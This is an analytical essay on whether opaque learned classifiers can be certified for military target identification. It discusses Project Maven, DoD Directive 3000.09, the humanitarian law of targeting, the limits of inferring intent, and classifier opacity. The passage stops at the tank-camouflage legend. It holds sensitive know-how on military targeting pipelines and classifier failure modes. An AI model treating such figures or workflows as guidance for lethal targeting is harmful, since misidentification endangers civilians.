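# Whether opaque learned classifiers can be certified for military target identification

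## How a learned target classifier works and what certifying it means

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and label objects of military interest, such as vehicles, aircraft and buildings, in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, and for most of that time they wrote the rules for recognising a tank by hand. Current systems mostly rely on a learned classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to give sensor data a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Such a program is called opaque because nobody can fully trace how it gets from its input to a label.

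Armed forces normally check weapons, and much of the software around them, formally before using them. One of these checks is certification, in which an accountable authority formally finds that a system meets stated requirements for stated conditions of use. People disagree about whether an opaque classifier can be certified when its job is to help decide what to attack. Much of the disagreement arises because they don't specify what the certificate would cover.

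### From image to alert

To the software, a frame of drone video showing a road, some trees and a vehicle is a grid of numbers, with a few brightness values for each pixel. One program, the detector, marks regions of the grid that may contain something of interest. A second program, the classifier, assigns each marked region to a category such as truck or tank. Engineers split the work this way so they can tune the detector to miss as little as possible and use the classifier to sort out what it has marked, according to an account by the vendor Sightline Intelligence on the trade site Unmanned Systems Technology.

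Inside the classifier the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output on. The last layer produces one raw score per label. Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for car. A standard formula, the softmax, turns each raw score z into a positive number, so that all of them add up to one:

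p(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

Here the formula gives scores of 0.66 for tank, 0.24 for truck and 0.10 for car. According to Sightline's account, these scores show only relative certainty, so 0.66 should not be read as "right two times in three". Because the scores must add up to one over the labels on the list, an object that is not on the list, such as a combine harvester, still gets a score for tank, which could be high. Some systems therefore include a check that rejects inputs unlike the training data.

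Finally, the software raises an alert if the tank score reaches a threshold that people choose. Designers often add simple rules, such as requiring an object to have a plausible size or to keep its label over several frames. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, the alert is a yellow box around the object on a user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

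### Where the weights come from

Developers set the network's weights by training it on labelled images. They show it an image and measure how wrong its scores are, usually as the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If the network gives a vehicle 0.66 for tank and 0.24 for truck, the error is −ln 0.66, about 0.42, if the vehicle is a tank, and −ln 0.24, about 1.43, if it is a truck. An algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. Training repeats this many times over the whole set of images.

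Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, show the process on a small scale. They took 1,066 pictures of armoured vehicles from a public website and sorted them into two folders, "friend" for the 497 pictures of Western-made equipment and "foe" for the 569 of Warsaw Pact-based equipment. They trained on 853 pictures and held back the rest. Because 853 is very few, they started with eight networks that other developers had already trained on a large general image collection, and made extra pictures by flipping, rotating and zooming the ones they had. They first froze the existing weights and trained only new layers added on top, then unfroze part of the original network and continued training in steps a tenth of the size.

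Parrish and colleagues' best network labelled 85% of the validation pictures and 91% of the test pictures correctly. The test result is weaker than it looks, because the test set was probably a single batch of 32 pictures, of which the best network got 29 right. All eight networks have test scores that match whole numbers out of 32. A bigger problem is that the labels taught the network to distinguish Western from Warsaw Pact designs, and Parrish and colleagues point out that states now sell combat vehicles across those old lines. A tank's design also stays the same when another side captures or buys it, so it doesn't establish who is using the tank. Target identification means establishing that a particular object is one that forces may attack, which requires more than a category label.

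The finished classifier is a short program plus a very long list of weights, between 2.3 million and 85 million of them in the networks that Parrish and colleagues used. In a 2017 Department of Defense news item, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, the first head of the Pentagon's Project Maven, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code. Any programmer can read that much code, but nearly all the information about tanks is in the weights.

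*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the peace organisation PAX, uses a landmine to explain a target profile, the general description against which a weapon matches what it senses. The mine's profile could be a force of more than 10 kg on a pressure plate. Anyone can read that specification and work out that a child may set the mine off. A classifier's weights also determine how it will classify a tank under a tarpaulin, but a reader cannot tell how by reading them.

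### Moving the threshold

To see what the threshold does, suppose ten vehicles pass in front of a camera. Five are tanks, and the classifier gives them tank scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The other five are trucks, with tank scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier labels as targets, which here is the share of the five trucks that it labels as tanks.

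| Threshold | Tanks found | Tanks missed | Trucks labelled as tanks | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 40% |

No threshold gets all ten right, because one truck scored higher than two of the tanks. Better training might separate the two groups' scores. With the current weights, changing the threshold can only trade missed tanks for trucks flagged as tanks, or the reverse, and the right choice depends on what happens after an alert. An analyst who will check every box anyway may prefer a threshold of 0.35, but a weapon that fires on every alert would hit two of the five trucks at that setting. A certifier therefore needs to know the threshold behind any accuracy figure.

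### From signature matching to Maven

According to Kayser and Pletsch, the main technique in the 1970s was statistical pattern recognition. The 1980s brought template matching, in which software looks for the part of an image that best fits a stored picture, such as the outline of a fighter jet. Bhanu's 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, covers the hand-built systems of the time, which detected a candidate, separated it from the background, computed its features, and then classified it. The designers chose the features, so an engineer could at least tell which measurement had made the system classify something as a tank. These systems could do well against plain backgrounds but tended to produce false alarms against cluttered ones.

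In the 1990s researchers began to combine templates with neural networks, and from the 2010s deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, increasingly took over. Deep networks compute their own features from the examples, which greatly improved performance but made the features hard for people to read. Deep learning also made data the scarce resource. In radar imaging, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) bases its whole comparison of methods on one public collection, MSTAR, because it is the most popular in the field. Good results on MSTAR do not by themselves show that a method works on other data.

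Project Maven put learned classifiers into operational use. The US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, founded it in April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Its first task was to process drone video from the campaign against ISIS, where analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The team was to organise the labelling of data and then supply computer vision for "object detection, classification, and alerts". Cukor named 38 classes of object as the immediate focus, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. According to an early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six people and soon had its software in use against ISIS.

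The name Maven now refers to both Project Maven, the wider programme that includes the classifiers, and Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. The platform shows the classifiers' detections on a map together with data from many other sources (179 in one command in 2024, according to an account cited by CSIS). In the same interface, a user can pick a detected object, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. People remain responsible for checking the labels.

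Maven's largest known use has been in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon officials who put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January, and credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Neither figure shows how many of those targets a classifier first detected. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), which argues for faster adoption, criticises US agencies for still relying mainly on people to analyse imagery. Both accounts may well be right, since a platform can spread quickly while people still do most of the image analysis.

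### What a certificate covers

This debate mixes up several different checks, including verification, which establishes that the developers built a system to its specification, and validation, which establishes that the system is fit for its purpose. A classifier can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the specification requires 95% accuracy on daytime pictures of ten vehicle types and testers confirm that accuracy, the classifier is verified, but it may still be useless to a unit that fights at night or encounters a vehicle type outside those ten.

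Certification draws on both, but it is a separate act because someone with authority signs for the result and can be held to it. Legal review is a state's check that it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires the treaty's parties to carry out this review. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons under its own rules. A commander's authorisation comes later and covers only the use of a particular system in a particular attack, at a particular place and time.

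The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, separately requires verification and validation, realistic testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders must then use a system in a way that fits its testing and certification. But the directive's glossary does not define verification, validation or certification.

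Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. Any certificate for a classifier is limited in the same way. It covers a stated function under stated conditions, such as particular sensors, weather, target types and levels of civilian presence. These limits matter more for learned systems because their performance is dependable only in conditions that the test data included. According to Sightline's account, even a change of lighting or camera can degrade it. Engineers call a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

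A general claim of quality is therefore no substitute. The US agency that runs Maven's work on satellite and drone imagery states in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models have improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That may be true. But the claim comes without the object types, the sensors or the conditions, so nobody could certify anything on the strength of it. (The agency has also started a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models, which suggests that it sees the gap.)

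The "stated function" part also limits what a certificate covers. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary military assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it remains unclear whether AI played any role. Even a classifier with a perfect certificate for recognising buildings would not have corrected an out-of-date map.

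### The same classifier in a weapon and in a decision aid

The classifier's function also depends on what its alert is connected to. If the alert goes to a screen, the classifier is part of a decision aid, a system that informs a human decision and applies no force itself. A classifier with identical weights is part of an autonomous weapon if its alert goes to a warhead with nobody in between. Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication, and that international forums have no agreed definition.

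Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites Anduril's Altius drones as a current example. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive says an operator must make the final call on each engagement. Rules and settings keep the drones in the semi-autonomous class, in which a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

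Under Directive 3000.09, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as one model of tank, does not count as one. A classifier's labels are general classes. If a weapon may attack anything its classifier labels as that model of tank, it is selecting its own targets, and the directive treats it as autonomous.

Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons, including those that only cue targets to an operator, need no senior review. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a platform that only displays detections seems to fall outside it. These rules may change. Constantin (2026) reported in June that the president had ordered an update of the directive (*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*).

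The difference exists because a person can catch a decision aid's wrong label, whereas nobody is there to catch an autonomous weapon's mistakes. An official quoted by Defense One (2025) said that analysts always look for corroboration before they declare positive identification, the check just before engagement that what is about to be attacked is the approved target. How many wrong labels people catch is uncertain, however, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

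However the alert is wired, the legal duty stays with the people who plan and carry out the attack. They must distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, and combatants from civilians, and may direct attacks only against military objectives and combatants. A category label alone does not establish that a target is one of these.

No one can say whether an opaque classifier can be certified for target identification without specifying the task, the conditions, and the evidence. The task could be to draw a box around an object for an analyst, to name a vehicle type, or to trigger a weapon. The conditions include the sensor, the threshold, the terrain, the opponent, and the number of civilians nearby. The certifying authority's evidence might include test results, mathematical proofs, an explanation of how the classifier works, or a record of past use.

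## Identifying an object and judging intent are different tasks

An armed force that has noticed an object still has to find out what it is, whose it is and whether the law allows an attack on it. Sometimes it also has to judge what the people inside are about to do. Cameras and radars supply good evidence of what an object is and much weaker evidence of the rest. Certifying a classifier to identify vehicle types therefore does not certify it to select targets or judge intent.

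### From detection to positive identification

NATO's procedure for planned attacks requires a lot of work between labelling an object and striking it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the stages. Staff look for people and objects of interest and open a file on each, recording where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. They check that the intelligence is accurate and current. In the next stage, validation, the headquarters formally decides whether the file describes a lawful military objective. The commander then ranks the validated targets and approves some of them. Just before firing, the operators must positively identify the target by sight, electronic sensors or any other available means. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff make the same checks in quick succession, often within one team.

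A classifier helps to find candidates at the start of this process, and it can help to confirm, just before anyone fires, that the object in the sights matches the file. Target identification covers everything between those steps, including the legal decision. That decision rests on the file, which may be weeks old by the time of the strike.

| Question | What settles it | Can an image or radar return contain the evidence? |
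|---|---|---|
| Detection: is something there? | A signal that stands out from the background | Yes |
| Classification: what type of thing is it? | Shape, size, heat or radar signature | Yes, unless someone hides or imitates the signature |
| Target identification: may forces attack this particular one? | Who controls it, what they use it for, and the law | Partly |
| Positive identification: is this the approved target? | A match with the file in place, appearance and movement | Mostly, once someone has supplied the file |
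| Legal status: is the object military, or the person protected? | Facts about use, membership and conduct, judged under the law | Sometimes |
| Intent: what is this person about to do? | Orders, messages, later conduct | Only indirect signs |
| Goals: what larger aim does the action serve? | Plans that people made elsewhere | Almost never |

The same intent can serve different goals. A pilot may intend to fly low over a ship to photograph it, to see how its crew reacts or to prepare for an attack the next day. The flight path could be the same in all three cases.

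NATO defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that the object in view is a valid military objective. This blurs one distinction in the table by making legal status part of the final check. But Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who observes that in practice forces can sometimes establish positive identification from a single intelligence source that doesn't convey the object's legal status.

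### What makes an object a military objective

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I sets two tests for a military objective. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*, the same definition binds every state as customary law, so it applies even to the United States, which has not joined the Protocol.

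How much a sensor can help depends on which of the four grounds applies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships and military radars are military by nature. A hill can become a military objective through its location, a hotel through its use while troops are staying there, and a bridge through its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. A photograph can identify the hotel without showing whether troops are staying there. For the bridge, somebody has to find out what the enemy plans to do, and the ICRC points out that the clues to such plans are too varied and context-dependent for a standard target profile.

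"By nature" is therefore the legal ground closest to what a classifier produces. A column of tanks on a road is about the best case. If the classifier labels each vehicle correctly, it has done most of what can be done from sensor data, and the labels also answer most of the legal question. But the tanks may belong to a friendly unit, which people check using reported positions and radio identification. One may already be burnt out, so destroying it would bring no military advantage. The crew of another may have climbed out to surrender.

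A civilian truck carrying artillery shells is a military objective by use, and only while that use lasts. The ICRC says the same of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front. The truck's status depends on its load, which a tarpaulin hides from a camera. Suppose that a classifier is right 95% of the time when it labels something a truck, and that one truck in ten on this road is carrying shells. Based on the label alone, the chance that a flagged object is a truck carrying shells is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. Even if developers improved the classifier until it never mistook anything else for a truck, the figure would rise only to 10%.

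Evidence of how the truck is being used comes from other sources, such as an observer at the depot, an intercepted delivery order, or drone footage that follows the truck from loading onward. If attackers lack that evidence and are in doubt whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes is making an effective contribution to military action, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is not. The ICRC warns in particular about weapons that search for utility trucks taken over by soldiers, because fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. In August 2026 it asked states to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

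### What protects a person

Appearance is an even poorer guide when the potential target is a person. Article 50 requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian. Crimes of War's *Art 51* quotes the treaty as protecting civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Whether someone is taking a direct part depends on what they are doing, and often on why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever the motive, but it counts as direct participation if the thief is taking the weapons to help the enemy. If the thief wants to sell them for personal gain, the theft is a crime and the thief remains protected from attack.

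An armed shepherd poses the same difficulty. In many rural areas people carry rifles to guard their animals, so a classifier could label "person" and "rifle" correctly without providing a sound basis for an attack. Membership in an armed group, messages to its commanders, or a pattern of movements over several weeks would settle the matter. Courts and militaries ask for such evidence. Sari notes that the US law of war manual rejects attacking someone only because he is a man of military age, and that Israel's Supreme Court has required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of the particular civilian.

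A soldier who starts to surrender is still correctly labelled "soldier", but attacking them is no longer lawful. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless. But there is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. Someone laying down a weapon may also briefly move like someone about to shoulder one, and a soldier lying still could be unconscious or taking aim.

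The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons cannot read such signs reliably. It bases this on examples, not measured error rates, so better gesture recognition could weaken the claim, but it would not give the white flag an agreed meaning. The stakes also rise as more of these weapons are used. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated its warning that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could strike wounded or surrendering combatants, and that this could breach the ban on giving "no quarter" (fighting so as to leave no survivors).

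### Hostile intent and the approaching aircraft

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its members may use force. They usually allow it in two situations. If a government has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members once they have identified them, whatever those members are doing, unless they have surrendered or become defenceless. Otherwise, troops generally have to see a hostile act or hostile intent. The US standing rules define hostile intent as a threat of imminent force against US forces or others whom they protect.

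The declared-hostile route depends on identity, so a classifier can help with it. Hostile intent depends on what someone is about to do. It differs from "purpose" in Article 52, which concerns an object's future use and may lie weeks ahead. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or burying a bomb. Soldiers judge which is most likely from how people nearby are behaving and what else they know about the place.

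Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show that when a warship's crew has minutes to decide whether an aircraft is a threat, identifying it correctly can help a lot or very little. On 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching jet that they knew was Iraqi, but they did not expect Iraq to attack an American ship. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a climbing airliner, for a fighter descending to attack. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A perfect aircraft classifier might well have saved the airliner, since an airliner on a normal climb is very unlikely to be attacking. It would have done little for the Stark, whose crew already knew that a military jet was approaching.

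Intent is rarely in doubt once a weapon is in flight. An anti-ship missile heading for a ship has no innocent explanation, which is one reason navies have long accepted automatic guns against missiles. The best-known is the US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980. Sari observes that navies have used such guns mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Their safety record is weak evidence that a system would be safe if it had to interpret a pilot's behaviour.

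### Who verifies the target

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, anyone planning an attack or deciding on one must do everything feasible to check that the targets are military objectives and that no other rule protects them. Sari asks how this duty applies when a weapon finds its own targets, and divides it into four elements. Someone or something must gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable that information is, decide what the target is in law (legal characterisation), and confirm that all of this applies to the specific thing about to be hit (individuation).

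The argument depends mainly on individuation, which means establishing what a particular object is. Agreement that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature doesn't establish whether the shape a sensor has just picked up is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty to verify a target applies to that particular object and lasts until the attack, so a target's place on an approved list is not enough if circumstances may have changed since it was listed.

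The law is less clear about how sure the attacker has to be. Sari collects the standards that different states use. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm that a misidentification would do. That is sensible law, but it makes a certifier's job harder because nobody can convert a standard such as "reasonable certainty" into a classifier score such as 0.9.

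Sari compares two configurations based on real Israeli weapons to see who does what. The Harpy is a munition that can circle over an area and detect radar emissions. It compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. If the radar switches off, the Harpy abandons the attack. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images with the help of deep learning. Normally the pilot chooses the target type and assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous weapon of this kind that searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows beforehand.

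| Element of verification | Harpy | Freer weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The machine listens for emissions | The machine searches images for several types of target |
| Reliability assessment | The machine tests the match against a level that people set | The same, but with features that the system has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People do it for the whole category before launch | People do it before launch, unless the system alters its own target profiles |
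| Individuation | The machine picks an emitter and strikes | The machine ranks the candidates, tracks one and confirms it before impact |

In both configurations, people decide that a category is lawful to attack, and the machine classifies a particular object as belonging to it. The weapons differ considerably in how directly they detect what defines the category. The Harpy looks for the hostile emission that defines its category, though even this depends on nobody else in the area using the same model of radar. The camera-guided weapon relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Sari accepts that its reliability depends on how closely the two sets of features correspond, so a certifier would have to test that correspondence.

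The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they must do so for every possible strike before activating it. Sari replies that this is impossible for individuation, because at activation nobody has yet found the particular object and so nobody can verify it. Taken strictly, the ICRC's rule would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not believe. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves each step to a human. But the duty to do "everything feasible" requires people to check a target if they can feasibly do so and would be more reliable than the machine, unless the disadvantages of the delay would outweigh the benefit of the check.

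Sari is right that the ICRC's position is hard to apply literally. But the ICRC has a practical answer: restrict the area and the target type so tightly that anything the weapon could match would be lawful to hit. On that reading, the two sides are closer than they appear, since both justify a weapon only under narrow conditions of use.

Sari's division of labour works for radars, air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns because they are military by nature, so people can settle the legal status of the whole category in advance. They can't do this for trucks carrying shells, because each truck's status depends on its cargo. A weapon searching for such trucks would have to take over legal classification from people, and a certificate for matching objects to a profile would not cover that task.

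An attacker must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and Sari argues that this weighing can only start once there is a specific target. If a machine has chosen the target, it must either send its data back to a person who does the weighing, do the weighing itself (which Sari considers beyond current systems), or break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby.

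### Why intent lacks a test set

Testers can check whether a classifier has labeled a vehicle type correctly. They can drive a tank and a truck past the sensor on a range, in rain and at dusk, and count the mistakes. After a real strike, someone can sometimes inspect the wreck. The range may not resemble the battlefield, and the enemy may use decoys, but each vehicle has a true type that people can usually establish.

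Intent is a fact, like an object's identity, but testers seldom have access to it. They could infer it from what the person did next, but people change their minds, and an attacker may turn back on seeing that the defenders are ready. If a ship fires first on an approaching aircraft, nobody learns what the aircraft would have done, so the records lack outcomes for the approaches that looked most threatening. Testers could instead ask experts to label intent from recordings, but the score would then measure agreement with the experts, including their errors. If hired actors play attackers and farmers on a training ground, a classifier may learn to recognize how actors play these roles. Captured orders and prisoners' statements come closest to the truth, although they are rare and cover an unrepresentative part of the cases.

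Even a famous and closely investigated case may not provide a clear label. Iraq said that its pilot had mistaken the Stark for an Iranian tanker, and did not let American investigators question him. Someone building a data set would therefore have no reliable way to decide whether to label the pilot's approach "intended to attack a US warship".

The problem is milder for legal status, where often the facts are obtainable but states disagree about the law. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) publication *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is a catalogue of cases for governments to practise on, meant to aid legal reviews and training, among other uses. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, it contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air,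 each with detailed legal questions. The compendium deliberately supplies no answers, so it is useful for debate but cannot serve as an answer key. Persi Paoli and colleagues explain that many disagreements about autonomous weapons go back to older disagreements about the law itself.

The argument against certifying intent classifiers is that nobody has a sound way to check whether a classifier's answers are right when the requirement is "recognises hostile intent". This argument holds even if software can sometimes infer intent. An authority could certify a classifier for a narrower requirement, such as "predicts whether an aircraft will come within ten kilometres in the next two minutes", because the prediction can be checked against what the aircraft does, at least when no one intervenes. The authority would then have to stop users from treating the prediction as a finding about intent.

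### People infer intent from behaviour too

Defenders of intent classifiers can fairly reply that soldiers also guess intent from behaviour, and often guess wrong. Ramos describes a related failure. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos authorised the shot, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. This was a misidentification rather than a misreading of intent, but it shows that trained people can be badly wrong even when several sources agree.

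Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped that day, but still wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat. Ramos argues that AI computes and does not judge, and that more data will not close the gap. As an argument about performance, this is hasty. If a system gets worse results than people, someone can investigate why, and calling the gap structural doesn't establish how large it is or whether it will last.

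Researchers have worked on inferring intent for decades. One branch, activity recognition, labels what a person or vehicle is doing, such as digging, carrying or turning. Testing these labels is manageable because people can check a video to see whether someone was digging, but they can't tell from the same video whether the hole was for a bomb or a drainpipe.

Plan recognition goes further and asks which goal would best explain the actions. The usual starting point is a list of possible goals and an assumption that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. In a method that Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2010, a planning program works out how costly each goal would be if the person took the observed steps, and how costly if they did not. A goal becomes more likely if the observed steps are on a cheap route to it. Bayes' rule then combines this with how likely each goal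 was beforehand:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / sum of the same product over all goals

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a ship, either to attack it or to pass by, and that 80% of attackers would fly this way and 10% of those passing by would. If one aircraft in a hundred is an attacker, the chance of an attack is 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 7%. If fighting broke out that morning and one in five is now an attacker, the same formula gives 67%. The radar track is identical in both cases. The results differ only because someone estimated the share of attackers differently before looking at the track, and that estimate depends on politics, intelligence and recent events.

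A system with more inputs could do better than a radar alone. Sari describes Habsora, an Israeli decision aid that reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a suspect's phone is at a given address. A system that also received intercepted orders might sometimes have direct evidence of intent, but the address check doesn't show what the phone's owner plans to do. The method also fails when the true goal is missing from the list, or when the enemy knows how the system works and behaves like a passer-by until the last moment.

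For PIE, a data set on whether pedestrians intend to cross the road, Amir Rasouli and colleagues (2019) had people watch video clips and judge what each pedestrian wanted to do. Their model estimated intention with 79% accuracy, but this figure measures agreement with the viewers. The approach is reasonable for a car, which can slow down if unsure, on a street where few pedestrians are trying to deceive it. For a weapon, the same approach would treat the viewers' suspicions as correct labels.

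The reply therefore refutes the claim that people can judge intent and machines cannot, but it doesn't show that a machine can be certified to do so. Showing that a machine judges intent better than soldiers do would require scoring both sets of answers, and there is no ground truth to score either set against. People on the spot do have one advantage that doesn't depend on a score. If they have time, they can gather new evidence by shouting a warning, calling on the radio or waiting. A machine could be built to do some of this too, and testers can check whether the aircraft answered the radio.

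Explaining a classifier's output does not explain an adversary's intent. If a system flags an aircraft as hostile, its developers may be able to show that the alert came from the aircraft's rate of descent and closing speed. The crew would still not know why the pilot was descending, even if the classifier were perfectly transparent.

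## What is opaque in a learned classifier and what explanation tools recover

A buyer may be unable to see how a classifier reaches its labels for several reasons. The vendor may refuse to hand over the weights or the training data, or the buyer may have both but employ nobody who can interpret them. The obstacle is a property of the classifier only if the buyer's best engineers could spend months on the files and still not know why it labelled a particular truck a tank.

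### Where the opacity comes from

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) separate opacity in practice, where a person could follow the system given enough skill and time, from opacity in principle, where no person could. They have mainly military systems in mind, and they build on similar distinctions that the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew in a 2016 article on machine learning.

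Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, at least in principle. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, suggest contracts that keep a company's system closed to the general market but let trusted government partners open and audit it. They also want militaries to build enough in-house expertise to judge what vendors sell them.

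The number of weights is a harder problem. Reading one weight per second, day and night, would take about 27 days for the smallest of the networks that Parrish and colleagues trained on armoured vehicles, and more than two and a half years for the largest. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a full review could be out of date before it was finished.

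Wood and Rebera also hold that virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in principle in core respects. Some of their reasons apply to target classifiers better than others. If a program rewrites itself in operation, nobody may be able to tell afterwards which code was running, but a classifier whose weights the developers freeze before delivery doesn't rewrite itself. Anyone with the weights can repeat every multiplication. Nobody has yet found a shorter description of those multiplications in terms a person could use. Perhaps none exists, but the failure to find one so far doesn't prove that.

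Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no software is inscrutable, because people can always understand a system at a higher level, through its design and goals and its inputs, outputs and outcomes. This is partly right, and most certification works this way. But nobody designed the features that a learned classifier uses, so knowing what its makers intended does not establish what it learned from the data.

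### Predictable, understandable and explainable

Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, starts from the common view that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, criticized the debate for leaving "predictable" and "understandable" ambiguous. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, also lists explainability, interpretability and reliability.

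Here, a system is predictable if someone can say beforehand what it will do with a given input, understandable if someone can grasp how it works, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for a particular output.

A combat assault dog is predictable without being understandable. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) observes that handlers can predict their dogs' behaviour very well without access to the animals' minds. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, including one for food the dog suspects is there and another for food it knows is there. A stranger would just see a dog sniffing, so predictability depends partly on who is predicting.

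Conversely, a simple sensor that fires whenever an echo exceeds 5.0 can be unpredictable even though an engineer understands it completely. If an object's echo hovers around 5.0, random noise decides whether the sensor fires. A pressure-plate mine is understandable and fairly predictable, but a particular detonation may go unexplained because nobody can tell what stepped on the mine. Software can attach an "explanation" to every output of a network that nobody understands without making the next output easier to predict.

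Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, its operators can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that this is equally true of a soldier or a simple program. It is more useful to ask what the drone would do if it met a given obstacle. People mostly learn how a classifier would respond to a given input by testing it, and tests can mislead if the classifier relies on something other than the object.

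### The tank legend

In one version of a well-known story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classified all of the researchers' photographs correctly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's. In the researchers' photographs, the tanks appeared on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

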